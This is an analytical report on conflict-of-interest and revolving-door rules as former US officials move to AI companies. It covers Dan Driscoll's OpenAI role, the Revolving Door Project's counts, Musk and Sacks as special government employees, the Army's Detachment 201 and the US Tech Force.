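Dan Driscoll's restrictions began only recently. The White House announced on August 31, 2026 that he was stepping down as Army secretary after 18 months (Finley and Madhani, 2026, *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll is stepping down after 18 months*). A source told Defense One that a main cause was Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's removal of the generals carrying out Driscoll's reforms (*‘Change agent’ Army secretary resigns*). On November 2, OpenAI appointed him to the new post of senior counselor for national security modernization. OpenAI said he would advise on AI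 for national and cyber security, particularly with American allies, and help its teams understand what security institutions need.

As secretary, Driscoll tried to bring AI into the Army's decision making and to let units closer to the fighting buy more of their own equipment. He also pushed for commercial software in place of programs custom-built for the military, Rogelberg reported. These changes enlarge the market for companies like OpenAI, which fits Zheng's "market-expansion" theory. But they also help OpenAI's competitors, and Driscoll justified them by citing how quickly Ukraine adapted its weapons during the war with Russia. Gwanhoo Lee, the American University professor who saw the hire as part of a trend, also thought it could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

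The law probably allowed former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll to accept pay from OpenAI immediately. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network, according to *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026). But the one-year compensation ban would have applied to Driscoll only if he had personally awarded a large OpenAI contract or made a similar decision about one, and an Army secretary usually leaves such decisions to subordinates.

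His other restrictions run from his last day in office in September 2026. Section 1045 presumably applies to him for the full two years, since he outranked every general in the Army.

| What Driscoll might do for OpenAI | When the law allows it |
|---|---|
| Advise its staff, behind the scenes, on selling to the Army | Now |
| Promote its models to an allied government | Now |
| Help an allied government lobby American officials | From September 2027 |
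| Ask an Army colonel or a Navy captain to buy a new product | From September 2027 |
| Ask a general, admiral or political appointee at the Pentagon to buy it | From September 2028 |
| Argue its side in a contract that was under his responsibility in his last year | From September 2028 |
| Argue its side in a contract that he worked on personally | Not while the contract lasts |

Because OpenAI emphasizes allies, much of Driscoll's work falls outside these bans. He can explain to a European defense ministry how the Army uses language models and recommend OpenAI's models. But if the purchase needed U.S. government approval, he couldn't help the ministry argue for that approval during his first year out of office.

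Driscoll can also contact most of the government outside the Pentagon, including Vice President JD Vance, a friend and former law-school classmate. The one-year ban covers only agencies where Driscoll served in his last year, so he could already contact Vance on OpenAI's behalf about export rules or a federal AI law. He would have to wait until September 2028 to lobby Vance about Pentagon business, because section 1045 also covers senior officials outside the department. His access outside the Pentagon matters because his connections inside it are probably less useful now. He left after months of tension with Hegseth, who had removed several of Driscoll's closest military colleagues.

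Driscoll was also acting director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (Nitzberg, 2026, *Former Trump Army secretary lands new job at tech company*). If he still held that post during his last year in government, the one-year ban also covers the bureau.

OpenAI listed Driscoll's duties when it announced the job but did not mention a recusal. The company had no legal duty to announce one, and the statutes bind him either way. But a public statement would let a rival lab see whether he was staying out of OpenAI's business with the Army. It would also help to know when the job talks began, because if they started while he was in office, he had to report them and withdraw from matters affecting OpenAI. He left two months before the announcement, so the talks could have begun before or after his departure.

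### The people who run the government business

Less prominent officials do more of the daily work. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence over government appointments, names several of them in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). In the table, "by August 2026" means the group listed the person that month, so the move may have happened much earlier.

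| Person | Former duties | Post at the company | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA, head of Cyber Command | OpenAI, board member | June 2024 |
| Dan Driscoll | Army secretary | OpenAI, senior counselor | November 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at the federal AI testing center | OpenAI, board member | September 2026 |
| Katrina Mulligan | Special operations policy at the Pentagon | OpenAI, national security partnerships | February 2024 |
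| Sasha Baker | Posts at the Pentagon and National Security Council | OpenAI, national security policy | By August 2026 |
| Morgan Dwyer | $39 billion chip investment program at the Commerce Department | OpenAI | August 2024 |
| Benjamin Schwartz | National security division of the same chip program | OpenAI | August 2024 |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI policy | OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | July 2026 |
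| Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca, Kristine Lee | National Security Council staff | Anthropic | By August 2026 |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts at Homeland Security, including work on its first AI task force | Anthropic, federal civilian business | By August 2026 |
| Alicia Romano | State Department posts, adviser on cyber and emerging technology at the National Security Council | Meta, public policy | By August 2026 |
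| Thomas Puppi | Cyber plans and operations at the Pentagon | Palantir, senior counselor | By August 2026 |
| Jared Lang | Policy adviser at Homeland Security | Palantir, deployment strategist | By August 2026 |

The Revolving Door Project describes Mulligan as a principal deputy assistant secretary of defense, but Claw Times, summarizing an investigation by the magazine Jacobin, describes her last post as a senior staff job advising the assistant secretary. The difference could determine whether the one-year ban on contacting her old colleagues applied to her, because the ban depends on seniority.

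The timing also suggests that OpenAI chose military work before it hired people to develop that business. In January 2024 the company was already defending new rules that dropped its bans on military work and weapons development. Mulligan joined the next month. She told a conference that by June 2025 she was working on four projects, with the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defense industry. Emery and Faccio think companies often hire from an agency because they expect to sell more to it, and OpenAI seems to have done so.

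Some of these people work for an AI lab and a defense contractor at the same time. Joseph Larson, who once led work on AI and autonomy for Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing battlefield data, heads OpenAI's government business. He has also become lead independent director of Arkenstone Defense, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director*. American cooling-off rules restrict his contacts with the government but don't stop him from holding both positions.

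Anthropic also has former security officials in roles outside its staff. In August 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Patrick Shanahan, who had moved from Boeing to the Pentagon and served as acting defense secretary. Richard Fontaine, a former National Security Council official who heads a think tank, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025. His position gives him more say in who runs the company than the advisers have, because the trust helps choose Anthropic's directors.

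Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over the company's agreement to put its AI on secure Pentagon systems, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). If employees who object to military work leave while former Pentagon staff join, the prevailing view inside a company can change without anyone changing their mind.

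### The Revolving Door Project's count

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, is the only broad count of these moves. By August 3, 2026, the group had found 98 senior Biden administration officials who had moved to the AI industry, and nine days later it reported more than 100. OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three. The group gave no separate figures for Google or xAI.

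The researchers searched for former officials who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority from titles and responsibilities and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They counted chip makers, lobbying groups, consultants and venture capital firms as part of the AI industry. The four companies with published totals account for 48 people, so more than half of the officials went to other organizations.

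These numbers are a poor measure of movement between security agencies and labs. All nine people at Meta came from the State Department or the White House, and one of them now manages a project on child safety. OpenAI's 22 include former staff of the Treasury and Justice departments. The method could also miss the most relevant people, since a former intelligence officer may have very little public biographical information. The definition excludes advisers who are neither employees nor directors.

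The count also covers only the Biden administration, so it leaves out Driscoll and Ball, who served under Trump, and can't show whether Biden's officials moved to AI companies more often than Trump's. Unlike GAO's payroll counts, it has no base rate, because the Revolving Door Project doesn't report how many senior Biden officials left government or how many joined banks, law firms and universities instead. AI companies were growing fast when Biden's term ended, so they would have hired many former officials even if they valued them no more than other employers did.

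The group says its purpose is to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, especially in AI policy or procurement. It acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some nonpolitical officials who had planned to stay in government, but says they could have found work outside AI. Its list helps identify people whose later decisions deserve checking, but its claim that hires like Mulligan and Baker could give OpenAI "a leg up in defense contracting" is an inference from their résumés.

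### What the labs got for their money

The Pentagon's 2025 awards don't show such an advantage. All four labs received the same ceiling, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been recruiting former security officials and the Revolving Door Project singled out no such group at xAI. Actual spending can still differ under equal ceilings, and a hire might have helped a lab get onto the list. But a simpler explanation is that the Pentagon wanted access to every leading American model. OpenAI's agreement to work on the classified network also has an explanation other than hiring, since it followed the collapse of Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon.

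Anthropic's experience suggests that political contacts can lose value when the administration changes. Its hiring of several former Biden staffers in early 2025 aggravated Trump officials working on AI, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. In June Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. A former National Security Council official still knew how the government buys technology, but the officials she knew best had left, and some of their successors saw her as an opponent.

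Hiring former Biden officials can't fully explain Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration, since OpenAI employed more of them and got on much better with the administration. Mulligan, Dwyer and Schwartz joined OpenAI while Biden was still president, whereas Anthropic's hires came just after Trump took office and looked more like a political choice. Anthropic also opposed a proposed ban on state AI regulation and later fought the Pentagon over how it could use the company's models. Either position could have angered the administration even if Anthropic had hired no Democrats.

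Anthropic tried to buy better political connections. It reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, and its outside lobbyists included Ballard Partners, a firm with ties to Trump. In May it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association. The lobbying did not stop the administration from forcing Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over export rules in June, though the company might have fared even worse without it.

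OpenAI hired Dean Ball the same month. He had been a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while a White House adviser. According to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026), he was to start on July 6 and lead a new team studying the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between labs and governments. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) says his work would also include the company's internal governance.

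Ball's case differs from a contract officer's because the AI Action Plan was general policy and named no company as a party, so the lifetime ban on specific matters doesn't apply to it. If he wrote something that helped OpenAI, it probably helped its American competitors as well, so comparing how he treated each lab would reveal very little. Ball has often criticized both the industry and the government, and OpenAI said it wanted him to "pressure-test" its thinking. That could be a good reason to hire him, though his knowledge of how the White House makes AI policy is also valuable to the company. OpenAI was handling Washington better than its rivals before he arrived, so he can't have caused its early success.

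OpenAI has since prepared for another change of power. In September 2026 it hired policy staff with ties to both parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). One of them, Jessica Schumer, took charge of policy and partnerships in the Northeast. She is a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* reported that other technology companies were making similar moves as a Democratic House became more likely. The former Biden officials at these companies could also become more useful, particularly if some of their old colleagues return to government. However, the Revolving Door Project wants the next Democratic president to give no senior AI posts to people who worked at a lab between the two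 administrations.

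## Elon Musk, David Sacks and special government employee status

Elon Musk and David Sacks advised President Trump in 2025 without giving up their businesses. Musk ran SpaceX, a large Pentagon contractor, and controlled the frontier AI lab xAI. Sacks was a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Both were special government employees, who are appointed for at most 130 days in a year and face looser ethics rules than regular staff.

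### How the status works

Congress created special government employee status in 1962 so that the government could borrow outside experts. Earlier conflict-of-interest laws had treated a scientist who came in for a few committee meetings like a full-time official. Cusick (2007), then head of the federal ethics office, cites a lawyer involved in the reform who recalled that qualified people had "time and again" declined such posts (*Counting Days of Service for Special Government Employees*). The Senate Judiciary Committee also called for "agency watchfulness and regulation" so that part-time officials would not abuse their access to help outside organizations, according to CBPP's *Unprecedented Use of Special Government Employees Raises Serious Ethical Concerns*.

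About 97 percent of the roughly 40,000 special government employees sit on advisory committees, according to a summary of the *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025* (Warren and Stansbury, 2025). Eric Schmidt, for example, served on a Pentagon innovation board while he chaired Google's parent company. A few have much more power, such as Tom Krause, who in 2025 oversaw the Treasury's main payment system while still running a software company with federal contracts.

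| Rule | Regular official | Special government employee |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery law and 18 U.S.C. 208 | Apply | Apply |
| Taking a private employer's pay for government work | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Representing others before the government | Mostly forbidden | Far fewer limits |
| Limits after leaving | Apply | Mostly the same |
| Public financial disclosure | Most senior officials must file | Only those with high government pay who serve more than 60 days must file |

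The disclosure rule depends on government pay, not wealth. CBS News put the threshold at about $123,000 a year, so a billionaire who takes no salary can file confidentially. Anita Dunn, an adviser to President Biden, drew criticism for a low salary that may have kept her under the threshold. In 2023, only 162 of 38,913 special government employees filed public reports, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Confidential filers list their shares but not their value.

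Before the appointment, the agency estimates how many days the person will work in the coming year. If it estimates 130 or fewer in good faith, the person keeps the status for the whole year, even if they work more than 130 days. According to Cusick's memo, any paid work counts as a full day, however brief and even on a weekend, but unpaid paperwork, a brief e-mail or a few minutes' reading at home does not count. At the end of the year the agency has to make a new estimate, and the first year's total affects whether it can again predict 130 days or fewer in good faith.

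Section 208 bars special government employees, like other officials, from taking part in matters that affect their finances, but it covers only "particular matters", such as a contract, an investigation or a regulation aimed at one industry. A plan to shrink the whole federal workforce usually isn't a particular matter, even if some of the cuts would help the official's company.

Officials can also get a waiver under one of two standards, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Members of advisory committees can get one only if the person granting it finds that the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict. Everyone else can get one only if their financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of their work. The White House or agency consults the ethics office but doesn't need its approval.

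### Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Trump said in February 2025 that Musk was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut federal spending, staff and regulations. But in court filings, the administration described him as a senior adviser to the president with no position in the White House unit that coordinated the work. His exact role made little difference under section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, because it covers advice as well as decisions. Musk left in May 2025.

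Musk's companies held nearly 100 contracts with 17 federal agencies in 2023, according to CBPP, a think tank that studies the federal budget. They also faced more than 65 actual or possible investigations, complaints and enforcement cases at 11 agencies that DOGE was helping to shrink or dismantle. DOGE teams could see sensitive federal data about companies, including Musk's competitors.

Musk could hardly have qualified for a waiver. To grant one, Trump would have had to find that Musk's financial interest was too small to affect his work, but Musk's stakes in SpaceX and Tesla were worth about $294 billion, or 70 percent of his fortune, according to figures cited by CBS News. Without a waiver, Musk had to stay out of any particular matter that affected his companies.

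The White House left it to Musk to identify his own conflicts of interest and recuse himself. In WBHM's *Trump hired Musk as a ‘special government employee.’ Here’s what that means*, Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, objected, "You're not supposed to judge your own case." If he judged wrongly, the decision whether to prosecute would fall to the Justice Department, which answers to the president who had appointed Musk.

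*Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report by Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff, gives the fullest list of allegations. It includes 25 items about federal business for Musk's companies during his 130 days in government, several of which concern the Pentagon. The Space Force awarded SpaceX a launch contract worth up to $5.9 billion, and SpaceX became a leading candidate to work on the Golden Dome missile shield. DOGE sought changes to Pentagon contracts, although SpaceX had made more than $7 billion from such contracts. Guided by a former SpaceX employee, the Pentagon also considered a contract to move military cargo by rocket.

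Warren's staff acknowledge that not every item on the list broke the law, though they say some may have. Many of the 25 items describe talks or proposals, and SpaceX was a major launch company long before Musk entered the White House, so it would have won some of this business anyway. To prove a violation of section 208, prosecutors would need evidence that Musk took a substantial part in a particular decision. Showing that his companies stood to gain, as the list does, would not be enough.

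The report also suggests that agencies may have been "seeking his favor". An official who expected Musk to influence his budget or job might have chosen SpaceX without hearing from Musk, even if Musk had fully recused himself. Section 208 would not apply to that official, who owned no part of the company, or to Musk, who had taken no part in the choice.

The AI allegation is that DOGE pushed agencies to use more AI, and even to replace staff with it, which could have benefited xAI financially, but also OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Pentagon made its award to xAI after Musk had left, and the ceiling was no higher than on its rivals' awards. This is weak evidence of favoritism toward xAI, although Musk could still have benefited from a larger AI market.

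Warren's staff also say that many enforcement cases against Musk's companies stalled or ended after Trump took office. The companies had faced potential liabilities of at least $2.37 billion in those cases. To connect this to Musk's position, an investigator would have to compare the cases with similar ones against companies whose owners had no White House post.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that hiring special government employees for their outside experience was "standard practice" and that Trump's were obeying the law, according to AlterNet's *Trump admin 'taking a loophole to an extreme'* (2025).

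### What the auditors could establish

GAO reviewed DOGE's staffing and ethics procedures but did not determine whether Musk had broken conflict-of-interest rules. It identified 206 people who had worked on DOGE from within the president's office, at least 27 of them special government employees. The White House said they received standard ethics training but did not provide training records or financial disclosures. Musk did not answer two letters from GAO, although someone signed for both.

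The Pentagon was more forthcoming, identifying 16 DOGE staff, all special government employees, and reporting that all had completed ethics training. Across the nine agencies that answered in detail, GAO received disclosure reports for 38 of 64 people. Some of the others were on loan and should have filed with their home agencies. Four of the public reports lacked certification, so their ethics review was incomplete.

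The federal ethics office asked the White House in March and April 2025 what it had done about possible conflicts of interest involving Musk and other DOGE staff. A White House ethics official replied that it had improved its procedures, and the ethics office considered the matter closed. It told GAO that it had not reviewed an ethics program in the president's office since 2023, and that several earlier administrations had declined such reviews.

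Ethics officials also said that since January 2025 they had received no waivers from the White House Office that required their review. This suggests Musk worked without one. But the White House issued waivers to Sacks in that period, so the officials may have been referring only to DOGE.

In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably exercised powers that the Constitution reserves for formally appointed officers. An appeals court suspended the judge's order later that month. The case concerned Musk's legal authority, not his financial interests.

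### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Sacks became Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. An executive order put the holder of that post in charge of a working group on digital assets (Federal Register, 2025). According to press reports cited in a letter from Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), he had not wanted to leave Craft or become a full-time official. Sacks said he wanted to spend half his time on policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

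Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in digital assets, at least $85 million of it his own. The sales included Bitcoin and shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood (Weiss, 2025). Sacks also began selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds because the funds might later buy digital assets (The Daily Hodl, 2025). A White House memo in June showed that he was also giving up holdings in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025).

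But he remained a partner at Craft and kept many stakes in private companies. The New York Times counted 449 AI-related investments that he and Craft still held, according to Gizmodo. A spokesperson for Sacks denied that he had conflicts of interest. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* lists the weapons maker Anduril among Craft's investments.

### The two waivers

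White House counsel David Warrington signed Sacks's first waiver on March 5, 2025. The Lever quoted it as covering "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. Under that wording, Sacks could help write a rule for all crypto exchanges even if he held a stake in one, but he could not help decide a government lawsuit against that exchange.

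Warrington acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but found them "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of his work because Sacks's remaining crypto stakes made up less than 3.8 percent of his investments. If Sacks had a billion dollars invested, 3.8 percent would be $38 million. Outsiders couldn't check the percentage because Sacks's disclosure form was confidential.

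*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that Sacks's second waiver, in June, covered his AI holdings. This waiver mattered more for frontier labs because Sacks helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and promoted the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI and Google had lobbied for the order. If the order reduced costs for AI companies generally, it may also have raised the value of Craft's investments.

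Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". The tax code supports part of his argument, because special government employees can't defer taxes when they sell for ethics reasons, as other officials can. But his claim doesn't contradict Clark's, because an official can lose money by taking a job and still profit from a decision he makes in it.

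Sacks also said the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. The crypto waiver mentions only a consultation, and adds that "ultimately, the waiver decision is within the sound discretion of the agency". The ethics office was in a poor position to object, because Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver, and an acting director held the post in May 2025. According to *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WH on OGE Director Vacancy* (Schiff, 2026), the last acting director stopped serving in December 2025, and by May 2026 Trump had not nominated a new director.

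Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that he worried less about Sacks's conflicts of interest than about his judgment, because he thought Sacks cared only about the industry's growth. If Bannon was right, selling every share would not have changed Sacks's advice.

### The dispute over his days

In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) released a letter in which eight lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on May 29 if he had worked every day since the inauguration, or on July 25 if he had worked every weekday. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he did government work.

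That was possible but left almost no margin, because someone who works two and a half days a week reaches 130 days in exactly 52 weeks. Substantial White House work from California would also have counted, so calls and meetings there could have put him over. The public had no daily record to check. Even if he went over, he would have kept his status for the rest of that year if the original estimate was made honestly.

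On March 26, 2026, 14 months after the inauguration, Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) objects that he stayed "well over 130 days after his appointment", but that count includes days he did not work. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had not served the 130 days consecutively.

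Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. The council is an advisory committee, so a member who needs a waiver faces the easier of the two standards. The Revolving Door Project counted 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. By June, Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI policy, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on his agenda inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

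### How the two cases differ

| | Musk | Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Left the White House post | May 2025 | March 2026 |
| Business to return to | SpaceX, Tesla and xAI | Craft Ventures |
| Link to the Pentagon | Ran a company with billions of dollars in contracts | Partner in a firm that invested in a contractor |
| Main safeguard | His own recusal | Sales of assets, with waivers for the rest |
| Most valuable kind of decision | A contract for SpaceX or a dropped investigation | A rule that helps many AI companies |

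Musk's conflict of interest was more dangerous for defense buying than Sacks's, because a single Pentagon award could be worth billions to a company Musk ran. Bias would also be easier to test for in Musk's case, since an investigator could compare how an agency treated SpaceX and its competitors before, during and after his time in the White House. That method would reveal little about Sacks, as with Dean Ball, because Sacks worked on policies that affected many companies at once.

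Sacks's conflict was also harder to remove than Musk's. Musk could in principle have stayed out of every decision about SpaceX and still cut budgets elsewhere, but Sacks couldn't have avoided AI policy because it was his job. He could have left Craft and sold more of his stakes, although shares in private companies can be hard to sell quickly.

### Whether they would have served anyway

In 1962, Congress wanted the status to let the government borrow specialists for limited work. That argument applies fairly well to Sacks, who had experience that few officials have and, according to reports Warren cited, would not take the job full time. But others from the industry accepted stricter terms, including Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who worked on AI policy alongside Sacks. The government may have needed someone with Sacks's knowledge without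 needing Sacks himself. The argument is weaker for Musk, because he helped to direct cuts across the government.

Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a bill in 2025 that would keep special government employee status but apply most regular ethics rules from the 61st day and the regular rules on outside pay after the 130th. It would also bar the owner or head of a billion-dollar company, or of a company with large federal contracts, from dealing officially with agencies that buy from or regulate that company. Under the bill, Musk could not have discussed contracts with the Pentagon in his official role, whether or not he thought he had a conflict of interest.

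The bill would have made public Sacks's disclosures, his waivers and a running count of the days he worked. It would also have required the ethics office to agree to the waivers, but that would add little protection while the president can fire the office's director and leave the post empty. As co-chair of an advisory committee, Sacks would also have to meet the stricter waiver standard. A separate proposal from Representative Larson's office would require officials, including special government employees, to disclose their financial interests in government contracts.

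Stricter rules might lead presidents to rely on friends who hold no government post. In his first term, Trump took advice from the investor Carl Icahn, whom the White House did not classify as a government employee. In May 2026, Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an executive order regulating frontier AI models, and Trump later issued a softer version. Musk had left the government a year earlier, so he did not need a waiver or have to recuse himself.

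## Executives in uniform and technologists on loan to agencies

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in Shyam Sankar as a lieutenant colonel in its reserve while he remained Palantir's chief technology officer. Three others took the oath with him: Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Agencies also borrow engineers on leave from technology companies, as well as academics and policy fellows paid by universities or foundations.

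### Detachment 201

The Army named the new officers' unit Detachment 201, after the code a web server sends when it creates something new. Sankar had offered his services about eighteen months earlier and recruited the other three, according to Mayes-Osterman's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* (2025). Officers normally need around 17 years to reach the rank these four hold. Members advise senior leaders on technology for at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, as Baker reported in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (2026).

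Money can't have been the attraction, since part-time pay at that rank is roughly $10,000 a year and Sankar, who had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before, promised to give his away. Access to senior officers is worth more than the pay. Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen officials, officers and analysts for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). They strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but nearly all had misgivings about how the Army had done it.

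Their main worry was that the Army had not required the four to recuse themselves from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the four would not make purchasing decisions and were not senior decision-makers. He added that the Army wanted competition and had no interest in favoring a company, and that its lawyers would decide what counted as a conflict, according to Defense One's *'Innovation Corps' tech execs are in training, but don't have assignments yet* (2025).

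Warren's answer covers awarding contracts but not advising the Army on what to ask for, which can matter as much. The Army also said that other reservists work for defense contractors. But few of them lead technology at a contractor, and Sankar holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

The lawyers did restrict Sankar's work. He told Mayes-Osterman that he would concentrate on recruitment and "talent" because the lawyers had found no conflict there. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, later confirmed that Sankar could not deal with any AI program as a reservist. These restrictions make it harder for him to favor Palantir, but they also deny the Army much of the expertise it wanted, since Warren had said the four would help it think about how it was using AI.

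By June 2026 the Army was describing stricter safeguards. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes a new spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, as saying that recusal from any matter affecting the officers' financial interests was "mandatory". The officers file confidential financial disclosures, and lawyers review each task. The law bars the officers from choosing vendors, and military lawyers can order them to sell investments.

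This may be less of a reversal than it seems. The rule Howard described covers the officers' work for the Army, but the criticism in 2025 was also about their work for their companies. Sankar could obey the rule in uniform and still discuss a sale to the Army in his job at Palantir, with a better idea than his competitors of what worries Army generals.

The Army says the first four officers influenced its analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in its own factories and depots, and early strategies for autonomous systems and defenses against drones. Miller said they had also helped plan how to place software developers in combat units. On June 10, 2026, the Army commissioned three more: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group, and Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures. By then Weil had left his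 post at OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Pullara may be the hardest to screen, because lawyers have to check his tasks against a portfolio of companies. The Navy was planning a similar unit, as Ceder reported in *Navy to commission tech leaders as officers for Navy Innovation Unit* (2026).

Nobody has shown that any of the seven biased an Army decision. In July 2025 the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the first four. In its letter, as MeriTalk quoted it, the group warned of "a real risk" of self-dealing but did not identify a case. OpenAI's $200 million award became public within days of Weil's oath, which looks bad, but the three other labs that received such awards had nobody in the unit. The lawyers' reviews of each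 task would be better evidence, because an investigator could use them to check whether, for example, an officer who worked on the drone strategy had recommended the kind of system his company sells.

It is also unclear why the advisers needed a commission. The Pentagon already brings in civilian advisers as "highly qualified experts". Miller argued that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform who can be sent into combat with them. Warren gave another reason: "We want them invested." An adviser who feels loyal to the Army may work harder for it, but he remains loyal to his company.

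### Tech Force and War Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. OPM wanted about 1,000 technologists to speed up the use of AI and solve other technical problems in federal agencies. The administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

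Most Tech Force places are for early-career engineers. The Revolving Door Project reports that they receive $150,000 to $200,000 a year for an initial two-year term. About 30 companies had become partners by January 2026, and more joined later. The partners include OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI. They provide training and mentors, and commit to considering Tech Force members for jobs afterward.

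The partners can also nominate their own employees. OPM planned to recruit more than 100 managers this way, who would take one to two years of unpaid leave. These managers become full-time federal employees, but they don't have to sell their shares and can return to their old jobs.

Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, shares that an employee receives in stages and usually forfeits by leaving early. This raised a legal problem for managers on leave. Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids federal employees to take private pay for government work, and shares the managers received while in government might count as such pay. OPM argued that the shares rewarded earlier work, and that almost nobody it wanted to hire would give them up. In March, the Justice Department (2026) agreed that staff could keep receiving shares their companies had awarded before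 they entered government.

That opinion barely touched on section 208, the conflict-of-interest law. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW "that's where the danger is." OPM had asked the Justice Department to assume that managers would stay out of any matter affecting their home company, and that government contracts did not dominate those companies' business. The second assumption is much more accurate for Microsoft than for Anduril.

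Suppose a manager on leave from OpenAI helps an agency choose a chatbot. She must recuse herself if OpenAI bids. If only Google and xAI bid, her choice could still determine which of OpenAI's rivals becomes established in the agency. She might also recommend that the agency use more AI, which could help OpenAI without involving any of its contracts. A recusal broad enough to cover all this would leave her with little AI work. Painter said the Bush administration would not have allowed someone with AI stock to advise the government on AI.

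OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has said the agency can deal with the ethics issues and that it would not put former company employees in charge of procurement decisions (Fortune, 2026). But he has faced questions about his own holdings. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) noted in its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) that he had publicly named the trading company Robinhood as a Tech Force partner. In June 2026 he reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of Robinhood stock. An OPM spokesperson said the ethics review had not required him to sell because the agency had no financial relationship with the company. CREW asked the inspector general whether Robinhood had gone through the same selection process as other companies, but offered no evidence that Kupor had chosen it because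 of his shares.

The program has grown slowly. By May 27, 2026, it had hired about 200 people, and its first manager from industry had yet to start, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The Biden administration's AI hiring drive had brought in about 250 people in roughly a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Critics had therefore been objecting mainly to a plan, since there were no managers' decisions to examine yet.

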